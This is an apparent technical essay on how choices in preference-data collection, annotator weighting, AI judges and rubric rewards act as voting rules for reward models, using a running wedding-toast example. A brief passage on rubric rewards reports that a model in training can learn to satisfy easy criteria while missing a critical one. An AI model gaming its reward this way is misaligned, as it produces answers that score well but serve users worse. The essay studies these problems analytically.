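| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.3 | A, by 0.40 |
| Soft targets of 75% and 95% | 1.8 | B, by 0.12 |
| Loss scaled by 1 and 3 | 3 | B, by 0.69 |
| Keep only strong preferences | Unlimited | B, on every remaining label |

All the methods except the first give more weight to people with strong preferences. A margin can at most double a label's influence when the scores are equal, whereas scaling has no such limit, and filtering discards the labels of a majority whose preferences are mild. These methods also reward exaggeration. With the scaled loss, for example, someone who calls every preference significant gets three times the influence of someone who calls every preference slight.

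Strength labels also change how much each pair matters. In the running example with all three toasts, everyone prefers B to C, but they might all say only "slightly better" because C is a clumsier version of B. Suppose they say "significantly better" whenever the teasing toast is involved. The soft targets then lower B's win probability over C from 1.0 to 0.75, and A wins by 0.59 to 0.58. The scaled loss gives an exact tie between A and B, and both the margin and the filter put A first. Strength labels helped the minority's favorite in the two-way contest, but here they help the majority's because B's lead depends on everyone's weak preference for B over C.

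Liu, Pan and colleagues proved that soft targets on any scale lead to the same expected loss as binary labels, provided that the average label on each pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. To meet this condition, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This asks annotators to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. The method also fails if annotators all round in the same direction. For example, if they all know that 60% of people prefer A, and the nearest option is "same", every label will record an even split.

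### Experiments with strength labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues also compared scales, again with simulated labels that met their condition by design. The smaller of their two models scored 76.7% on RewardBench with either-or labels, 80.2% when the labels included ties, and 81.0% with five levels. Adding ties accounted for 3.5 of the 4.3 percentage points gained.

Wang and colleagues used human labels and a 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary Bradley-Terry and the margin version both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its next dataset largely because of this result. But the filtering had already removed every pair whose remaining labels disagreed about which response was better. The comparison therefore shows that strong labels are useful for learning, but it doesn't test whether a strong minority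 should outvote a mild majority on the same pair.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers choose the margins, weights and targets by hand. They instead learn cut points along the scale of score differences. A score difference that falls between the two middle cut points counts as "about the same", one just outside them as "slightly better", and so on. With only three levels and symmetric cut points, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Strong labels still affect the scores more than slight ones, but the data determine how much more.

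They trained three language models on two NVIDIA datasets. These are the average RewardBench scores, with the best of the four methods in bold:

| Dataset and model | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft target | Learned cut points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
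| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

Learned cut points did best in three of the six rows, and no fixed method consistently came second. Soft targets ranged from last to first depending on the model. A developer choosing by benchmark score could therefore end up with any of these methods, which weight strong opinions differently, for reasons unrelated to whose opinions should count.

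Afsharrad and colleagues also found that learned cut points made mistakes smaller. Their method made 282 errors on RewardBench, down from 433 with ordinary Bradley-Terry, and the average score gap on errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of the drop in the gap may just reflect a smaller overall scale of scores, since their method penalizes large cut points.

### Ratings

Annotators can grade each response separately instead of comparing responses, and the developer can train the reward model to predict the grade. The usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the grade. If several people grade the same response differently, their average grade minimizes this loss, so Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that regression on ratings converges to the average. The voting rule is then score voting instead of the Borda count.

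As the opening section showed, score voting can pick either winner in the running example. Every row below fits the same rankings:

| Ratings of A, B, C by the 60% | Ratings of A, B, C by the 40% | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | B |
| 5, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | A |
| 5, 4, 1 | 4, 5, 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | A |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

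The third row illustrates the standard objection to ratings, that people use scales differently. The 40% may dislike the teasing toast just as much as in the first row but be too polite to give anything below a 4. B loses because their grades are all near the top of the scale. It wins only if they grade it more than 1.5 points above A, and a cautious grader may never use a gap that wide.

Comparisons avoid this problem because they ignore how far apart the grades are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that replacing each person's rating of a response with its percentile among all of that person's ratings, then averaging across people, gives the Borda count. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

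In one of their simulations, responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people value it at twice its number and the other half at zero. The response 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than the response 0.7. But half the people rank 0.9 at the bottom, so its Borda count is only about 0.5, while the Borda count of 0.7 is 0.8. The reward model trained on comparisons closely followed the Borda count.

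Which result is better depends on the case. With the college-admissions chatbot, averaging would protect the low-income students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Learned cut points solve only part of the scale problem. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted up to 100% of the strength labels by one level, their method's accuracy barely changed, because the cut points moved to compensate. But all annotators share one set of cut points, so the method can't correct for one annotator being more cautious than another.

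Ratings and comparisons can also disagree for the same person. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) proposes converting the ratings of two responses into a ranking and checking whether it matches a direct comparison. In HelpSteer2, the difference between two responses' helpfulness grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the direct preference. Wang and colleagues still got poor results when they turned ratings into comparisons for Bradley-Terry training. They suspect that people judge differently when they grade responses one at a time.

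HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could test the two approaches against each other. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the 92.7 of the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. The best result, 93.7 before a final adjustment, came from training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. The voting rule in that case probably depends on how long the second stage runs, since more training on comparisons would move the scores away from average ratings and toward a Borda count weighted by strength of preference.

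## Who labels what, and how much

The calculations so far assumed that the labels on every pair come from the two groups of annotators in proportion to their size, 60% and 40%. But the training loss adds up labels, not people. Someone who labels 2,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 200, and someone the developer never hired has none. (As before, the toast calculations are original derivations.)

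### Label counts as voting weights

Earlier, A needed support from more than two thirds of annotators to win under the Borda count. When some annotators label more than others, those who rank A over B over C must instead supply more than two thirds of the labels on each pair.

These annotators make up 60% of the population, so they fall short of two thirds if everyone labels the same number of pairs. They pass it if each of them labels just over a third more pairs than each of the others. A single annotator can also change the result. If 99 of 100 annotators label 100 pairs each, and the last one, who likes teasing, labels more than 2,100, A wins.

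The result also depends on how many annotators there are and how evenly they divide the labeling. Suppose a developer recruits 40 people at random, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, and each gives the same number of labels. A wins if at least 27 of them like teasing, which happens about 21% of the time, however many labels each person gives. If 8 of the 40 give 80% of the labels, A's chance rises to about 32%, because the result then depends mostly on those 8 people. With 300 annotators who label equally, A's chance falls below 1%.

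Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed *PluriHarms* to weight annotators equally. They recruited 100 people through the platform Prolific and had each of them rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, so each person has 1% of the vote on every prompt. Doing this for a reward model would be expensive, because having 100 people judge each of 30,000 pairs would take 3 million labels.

A developer who records which annotator gave each label can make every annotator's total weight equal by dividing each label's loss by the number of labels that person gave. The drawback is noise, since one hasty label from someone who labeled a single pair would count as much as 2,000 careful labels from someone else. A simpler option is to cap the number of pairs each person may label.

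### Different pairs for different people

Equal workloads don't guarantee equal influence if the groups see different pairs. Everyone prefers B to C, so it makes no difference who judges that pair. The winner depends on who judges the other two. If the three pairs are equally common, the Borda counts are:

| Who judges A–B | Who judges A–C | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
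| Only the 60% | Everyone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Only the 60% | Only the 60% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A |
| Only the 60% | Only the 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Three-way tie |
| Only the 40% | Only the 60% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | B |

In the fourth row, the labels form a cycle even though every annotator is consistent and the population has a Condorcet winner. In the last row, no label favors A over B, although 60% of people prefer A. Buying repeat labels and taking the majority label for each pair wouldn't help, because all the labels on a pair would still come from the same group.

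Real assignments are rarely this extreme, but assigning work by topic, language or skill can produce a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 60% of English-speaking annotators and 80% of Spanish-speaking ones like the teasing toast, and 90% of the labels are in English. If the reward model learns the two languages separately, A wins in Spanish and B wins in English. If it treats toasts alike in both languages, the pooled share is 62%, so B wins in both, although the Spanish speakers would have chosen A.

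There is often a good reason to assign annotators by skill. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people who rate technical requests about nuclear reactors or hacking may not know enough to judge the danger. Experts know more, but they may also have different attitudes. In PluriHarms, more educated annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, as did men and liberals, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These effects were small. Annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues let the traits interact, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Such traits therefore predict an individual's vote poorly, but consistently drawing more of a topic's annotators from one group could still decide close cases.

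### Deciding who may vote

Developers also decide whose preferences train the reward model when they recruit and screen annotators. They commonly give applicants a trial set of comparisons and keep those who agree with the developer's staff. OpenAI used this test, among other checks, to select contractors for InstructGPT.

Suppose the staff prefer conventional toasts, and 30% of the trial pairs set a teasing response against a conventional one. An applicant who likes teasing but otherwise agrees with the staff matches them on 70% of the pairs. With a passing mark of 75%, the developer rejects everyone in the larger group. If only 20% of the trial pairs involve teasing, they all pass. Staff who enjoy teasing could tip the result the other way by rejecting just over a quarter of the smaller group, because more than two thirds of those hired would then come from the larger group. A trial that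 uses only pairs with a clear answer, like B against C, measures how careful applicants are without screening them by taste.

Removing inconsistent annotators seems fairer because it compares each person's ratings with their other ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues show why a developer might want to remove them. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, another annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

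But annotators' consistency may be related to their views. For each PluriHarms annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. When they split the annotators at the median, the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Keeping only that half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

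Their abstract reports that this kind of filtering flipped the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives smaller figures. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 (7%) when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. A developer would keep only the consistent half, so the 11% figure is the relevant one.

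The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts, so someone who rates a mild privacy prompt low and a severe one high will vary more within the theme than someone who objects to the whole theme. The filter may therefore remove some people for making careful distinctions. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't exclude an identifiable social group, but it would exclude many of the more permissive judges. Annotators rated prompts rather than competing responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

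Asking the same question twice is a cleaner test of reliability, because someone who consistently prefers teasing toasts passes as easily as someone who consistently prefers conventional ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can't show whether two reliable annotators interpret the question the same way, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other to mean emotionally supportive.

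It can also be hard to tell carelessness from a mild preference. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which estimates how attentive each user is, gives the example of a user who picks one side 60% of the time. This user may be fully attentive and lean slightly toward that side, or may always prefer it but pay attention only a fifth of the time and pick at random otherwise (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). A developer who removed this user for carelessness might therefore be removing someone with a mild preference. The paper's method adds a penalty term to its estimates to help choose between such explanations.

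### What one label per person can't show

A 60–40 split between the teasing toast and the conventional one might mean that two groups have opposite tastes, as in the running example. It might also mean that nobody cares much and everyone picks the teasing toast 60% of the time. If each annotator gives one label, the data look the same either way. The difference matters because B's supporters lose something they want in the first case, while almost nobody does in the second.

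Now suppose the developer asks each annotator about two similar weddings:

| Population | Teasing both times | Conventional both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with fixed tastes | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone leans slightly toward teasing | 36% | 16% | 48% |

The second label separates the two cases. Let p be one person's own chance of picking the teasing toast, and assume that the person's two answers are independent given p. Then

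$$\text{share who pick teasing twice} - (\text{share who pick teasing once})^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where "once" refers to a single question, and Var(p) is the variance of p across people. It is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the two groups and zero when everyone leans the same way.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use an evenly split population to prove the limit on single labels. Suppose half the population values responses by some set of feature weights, and the other half by the exact opposite. If the first half picks a response with probability σ(Δ), the other half picks it with probability σ(−Δ), so the average is 50% on every pair. It would be 50% for any other weights, or if everyone were indifferent, so adding annotators doesn't help tell these cases apart.

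Such data therefore can't help a developer avoid responses that divide people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that favors equality would choose the first, and single comparisons can't show which response is which. Forced choices add to the problem because annotators can't record indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether recorded disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from this hidden indifference, or from both.

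### Two comparisons, or a choice of three

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much each extra answer reveals. They represent a response as a list of numbers and a person's preferences as an arrow θ in the same space. The value of a response to that person depends on how far it points along the arrow. A comparison is then a direction q, the difference between two responses, and the person picks the first response if θ · q is positive. When the developer draws q at random from all directions,

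$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q \ge 0\}\,q\big] = c_d\,\theta$$

where the indicator is 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and c_d is roughly 0.4/√d in d dimensions. Averaging q over the questions where the answer was "first" therefore gives the direction of θ. Averaging over many people with one question each gives the population's average arrow, which is enough to find the response with the highest average value.

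One comparison per person isn't enough to find how much people differ, because opposite preferences, θ and −θ, cancel out. If each person answers a second comparison, the developer can multiply the two answers, and the product doesn't cancel because it is the same for θ and −θ. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences. One graded question per person, such as whether the first response is much better, also works for almost every cutoff, because someone who doesn't strongly prefer the first response needn't strongly prefer the second, so the answers of opposite groups no longer cancel out.

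The positive result about averages is compatible with the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that comparisons can't always recover the order of average values. It is also compatible with the conclusion of Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that anonymous labels can't reveal the average reward. Ge and colleagues get a positive result because they give every arrow the same length, so nobody has more at stake overall than anyone else. This assumption excludes cases like that of the low-income students who needed information about the Pell Grant much more than other users needed it hidden. Ge and colleagues also assume that value is linear in the features, that the developer can find a pair of responses for any direction, and that new annotators keep coming from the same population. The graded question also requires everyone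 to use the same cutoff.

Shirali and colleagues use a second label from the same annotator to improve direct preference optimization, which otherwise ranks responses by Borda count. Their correction is only approximate. They also give an exact method for the case where one person of every type judges each pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. To see why that can work, suppose that two types favor a response by Δ₁ and Δ₂ and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds that both pick it rather than both reject it are

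$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta_2)}{\sigma(-\Delta_1)\,\sigma(-\Delta_2)} = e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}$$

so the cases of agreement reveal the sum of the two preferences. If one type likes a response by 1 point and the other dislikes it by 2, both reject it about 2.7 times as often as both pick it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method that trains the language model directly can use the remaining pairs. A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, at greater cost.

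The alternative to a second comparison is to ask each person for a favorite among three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that one such answer per person can identify the distribution of preferences, given enough variety in the responses. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result when people's values for the responses follow a multivariate normal distribution. They use the identity

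$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is the favorite of the three})$$

which holds because anyone who prefers B to C either has B as the favorite or puts A above it. In the two evenly split populations from the section on rankings, this share is a half when B is nobody's favorite and a sixth when B is the favorite of a third.

These results depend on strong assumptions about the source of each answer. Suppose everyone draws a fresh ranking for each question, A over B over C with probability 60% and B over C over A with probability 40%. If each person chooses only once among the three options, the data would look the same as if two fixed groups held those rankings. Chidambaram and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each person's inconsistency follows the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three options. They also assume that the prompts an annotator sees are unrelated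 to that person's preferences, which may fail if the developer assigns work by topic or skill. Asking the same person a question more than once can directly check whether their ranking changes.

A developer who can identify the groups has options other than Borda. Chidambaram and colleagues use all of each annotator's labels to sort annotators into likely types, train a language model for each type, and combine these into one model that limits the largest loss for any type, compared with that type's own model. In the first set of grades from the opening section, 60% of annotators grade A, the teasing toast, at 5 and B at 4, while 40% grade A at 1 and B at 5. If we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the combined model writes the teasing toast one time in five, and each group loses 0.8 points on average. Group sizes don't enter this calculation, so the result would be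 the same if 90% of annotators liked teasing.

### Tactical voting

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists vulnerability to manipulation among the problems that preference training inherits from voting. In the earlier example, the 60% got A to win by falsely saying that they preferred C to B, but not all of them need to lie. If a fraction f of them do, B's Borda count is 0.7 − 0.3f, so A wins once f exceeds one third, or 20% of all annotators. The other 40% can't lower A's count by lying, because they already rank A last. With majority labels from large groups, A wins anyway and nobody gains by lying.

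The 60% can get the same result without lying if they each label just over a third more pairs. Most contractors probably have little reason to try either tactic, since they have no stake in which toast wins and don't know how the developer will combine the labels. Users who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions have more reason to try, especially on political topics. Test questions with clear answers can expose someone who keeps choosing C over B, but repeat questions won't catch someone who gives the same false answer each time.

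### When nobody records who gave which label

A developer must know which labels came from the same person to reweight labels, cap workloads, check repeats or compare two answers from one person. A random number for each annotator is enough, but Ge and colleagues write that preference datasets typically don't keep even that.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to do without labelers' identities. Their method starts with a pool of candidate reward models and goes through the recorded preferences one by one in random order. At each step it discards the candidates that get the preference wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different orders select different survivors, which may correspond to different groups. They argue that losing identities matters for tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot,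 but not for typical language-model training, where each response is treated separately.

But the same people use a chatbot for many requests. Suppose they ask for a wedding toast one day and a retirement speech the next, and each time 60% get the style they prefer. If the same 40% are in the minority both times, they miss out twice and no one else misses out. If the two preferences are unrelated, only 16% miss out twice and 48% miss out once. Single labels without annotator IDs look the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell whether the same people keep getting a style they don't prefer.

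## When the annotator is an AI model

Language models now supply many of the labels in preference data. A developer who uses an AI judge, meaning a model prompted to compare or grade responses, can easily keep track of who gave each label. But the developer must also decide whether to record the judge's answer or its probability, how often to ask, and which principles to put in the prompt, and each of these choices can change the voting rule. (The toast calculations are again original derivations.)

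### One judge, asked many times

A language model computes a probability for each possible answer. Suppose an AI judge prefers A to B with probability 60%, A to C with probability 60%, and B to C with certainty. These numbers match the running example, but here they describe one judge's uncertainty instead of shares of people. A developer can turn them into labels in several ways:

| Label on each pair | Average label for A over B | Average label for B over C | Winner |
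|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself, as a soft target | 60% | 100% | B |
| One sampled answer | 60% | 100% | B |
| The majority of five sampled answers | 68% | 100% | A |
| The most likely answer | 100% | 100% | A |

Soft targets and single samples give the same loss on average, so both lead to the Borda count. Taking the majority of repeated samples exaggerates the margins, as it does with groups of people. As the number of samples grows, the majority approaches the judge's most likely answer, which gives the Copeland rule.

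Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, has a similar effect. Halving it doubles the log-odds of each answer, so a 60% probability becomes 69%. Below a temperature of about 0.58, A wins even with one sample per pair.

Drawing more samples from an AI judge does not add voters. If 60% of people preferred A to B but the judge picked A 45% of the time, more samples would make the labels favor B more consistently, contrary to the majority's preference.

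Discarding the probabilities also seems to make judges less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely answer with the average of its answers weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B graded responses on a nine-point scale, its most likely grade was the same for both responses in 35% of RewardBench pairs. The average grade was still higher for the right response in 69% of those tied pairs, so the judge had real preferences that its most likely grades didn't show.

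Asking the judge to reason first made its probabilities more extreme. In the tests that used grades, the average grade was usually more accurate when the judge didn't write out its reasoning. The judges were 2024 models, and the accuracy tests used pairs with one accepted answer, so the results may not apply to newer judges or to questions of taste.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used people's labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. For each of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, the researchers showed the model a conversation, two responses and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. They rescaled the model's probabilities for the two options to add up to 1 and used them as soft targets. These worked much better than targets rounded to 0 or 1, and the researchers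 attributed the difference to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

Each label used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Because the loss is linear in the target, training on these labels has the same expected loss as training on the average of the annotator's probabilities under all 16 principles. The principles therefore act as equally weighted voters, and a reward model that pools across similar prompts ranks responses by their Borda count.

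Suppose each of the 16 principles leads the model to a confident answer, and some favor the order A, B, C while the rest favor B, C, A. A wins only if more than two thirds of the principles favor the first order, so B wins when 10 do and A wins when 11 do. A developer could therefore change the winner by rewriting one principle, and stating the same concern in four principles gives it four votes. Taking the majority across all 16 on each pair would put A first with only 9.

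The researchers also tried having the model reason before answering. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Clamping them to between 40% and 60% made the trained model's responses less extreme.

Clamping doesn't affect the ranking if every probability is near 0 or 1, because each label then becomes 0.4 or 0.6 and all the margins shrink by the same factor. B still wins the running example. But clamping the graded probabilities in the table above would turn 60%, 60% and 100% into 60% on all three pairs. Every win would then count the same, as under the Copeland rule, and A would win. With a looser clamp of 20–80%, A and B would tie.

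### Panels of different models

Using several models can add voters, but fewer than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labeled. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then k judges carry about as much information as

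$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. The first five provided 2.0 of that, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. By the same measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

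Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of preference pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker open models, each used with two different prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5. The weaker panel's majority vote was much less accurate, however, so Hossain and colleagues warn against treating the equivalent number of independent judges as a measure of accuracy.

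Both studies measure shared mistakes on questions with reference answers. They don't test whether models also share preferences when there is no reference answer, as when choosing between two toasts, though models that fail on the same items may well do so.

A panel of models also differs from a group of people because the same models usually judge every pair. Suppose three of five models rank the toasts A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If the developer keeps all five labels, B wins with an average win rate of 0.7 to A's 0.6. If the developer keeps only the majority label, A beats B for every wedding. Five people drawn afresh for each pair from a population with the same 60/40 split would favor A over B only 68% of the time. A fixed panel therefore reaches the full Copeland rule with very few judges, but the result reflects only those judges' preferences.

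Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on a panel's grades, which is a form of score voting. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical and scientific questions. When training used a single judge and only the choice of judge changed, the trained model scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical test. The untrained model scored 0.257. Training on the average of two judges' grades gave 0.307, lower than training on the better of the two alone.

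Their best method scored 0.364. It gives each judge a weight of 1/(1 + variance), where the variance measures how spread out the judge's probabilities are over the five grades. A judge split evenly between grades 1 and 5 has a variance of 4, so it gets a fifth of the weight of a judge that is certain. The method also ignores responses on which the judges differ too much, by giving them the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If one judge gives the teasing toast a high grade and the other gives it a low one, training neither encourages nor discourages it. Unlike the filter for human labels in an earlier section, which favored the majority's choice, this filter gives a divisive response no influence.

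### Principles and rubric items as voters

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to use one. The developer can have an AI judge check each criterion separately and then add up the results. Or the developer can give the judge the whole list and ask for one overall score, which leaves the voting rule to the judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the first way:

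$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The result is then clipped to the range 0 to 1. Each criterion acts as a voter who approves or disapproves of each response, and its weight is its number of votes.

Suppose a rubric for wedding toasts gives "funny" a weight of 1, "suits every guest" a weight of 2 and "well worded" a weight of 1. Toast A is funny and well worded, while toast B suits every guest and is well worded, so B wins by 3 votes to 2. If the developer adds two easy criteria, each with a weight of 1, that only A meets, A wins by 4 to 3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that this kind of compensation can teach a model in training to satisfy easy criteria while missing a critical one.

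*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, marks some criteria as non-negotiable to limit how much good scores can offset bad ones. A response that violates one of these criteria gets a penalty score for the criterion's whole dimension, such as tool use. This is close to a veto, but the final reward is a weighted average over dimensions, so good scores on other dimensions can partly offset the penalty.

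Developers also have to decide which criteria count. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each draft a checklist, and another model merges them, keeping only the items that most of the drafts include. If only one draft mentions guests who dislike teasing, the merged checklist leaves that concern out.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) studied judges whose scores are the log-odds of "yes" against "no" on each criterion. A criterion's real weight is its stated weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that don't. If "funny" and "suits every guest" have equal stated weights but gaps of 8 and 4, "funny" has twice the influence, just because it is easier for the judge to recognize.

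Correcting this made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the true answers to give every criterion the same gap, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Replacing each score with a yes or no lowered the share to 31%, partly because it produced many ties. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses. In all of these tests, the correct ranking orders responses by the number of criteria met, which assumes that each criterion should have one vote.

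### Worse on every principle, but scored higher

Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles as the voters in Ge and colleagues' result that a reward model can violate a preference all voters share. This means a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Their simplest example has a single principle. Suppose it values feature 1 at 0.5 and feature 2 at 1, and the reward model must choose feature weights whose squares add up to 1:

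| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value under the principle | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The principle ranks R above Q, but the best fit ranks Q above R. P differs greatly from both Q and R, almost entirely in feature 1, so the fit puts nearly all its limited weight on that feature. These numbers are a worked case of the paper's general example. With several principles, disagreement among them limits the weights, just as disagreement among annotators does.

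Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail too. They use two principles, one with two thirds of the vote and the other with one third, that disagree on every pair of responses except one. They place enough responses to force the best polynomial into a particular shape, then add a response very close to an existing one. Both principles prefer the new response to its neighbor, but the polynomial slopes the wrong way there and scores the new response lower. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights.

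The constructions need more responses as the model gets more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that extra flexibility doesn't guarantee that a model avoids this failure, but they don't show how often it occurs in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

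Their remedy for linear rewards is to compare responses whose feature differences have equal length and point in every direction equally often. This restores unanimity even on pairs missing from the data, provided that at least two principles differ. With such data, the loss from each principle depends only on the size of the weights and the angle between the reward's direction and the principle's. If a reward went against a unanimous preference, turning it toward that preference could bring it closer to every principle. Every principle's loss would then fall, so the original reward couldn't have been the best fit.

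Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the differences are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

The reward can still contradict majorities, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a defect. With two principles, following the majority would mean ignoring one principle until its share of the vote passed 50%, then ignoring the other.

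### A few annotators behind millions of labels

Developers can also use a small set of human labels to guide a much larger set of machine labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did this to produce 26 million training pairs from public datasets. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, checked pairs by hand. The paper reports a pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. That would come to about 100,000 pairs, well below the upper limit of 500,000 mentioned earlier.

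When the pipeline's AI judges label a new pair, their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs that people have already labeled. The developers also train a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. In the large automatic stage, they keep a pair from the public data only if its original label agrees with the gold model and with either the AI judges or a second reward model. For an experimental version, they also train on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

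The human labels improved both the AI judges' agreement with annotators and the reward model's benchmark scores. AI judges alone matched the annotators on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, they matched on 93% and 84%. Without human guidance, the reward model's average benchmark score leveled off at around 74, compared with 83 for the full method at the same stage.

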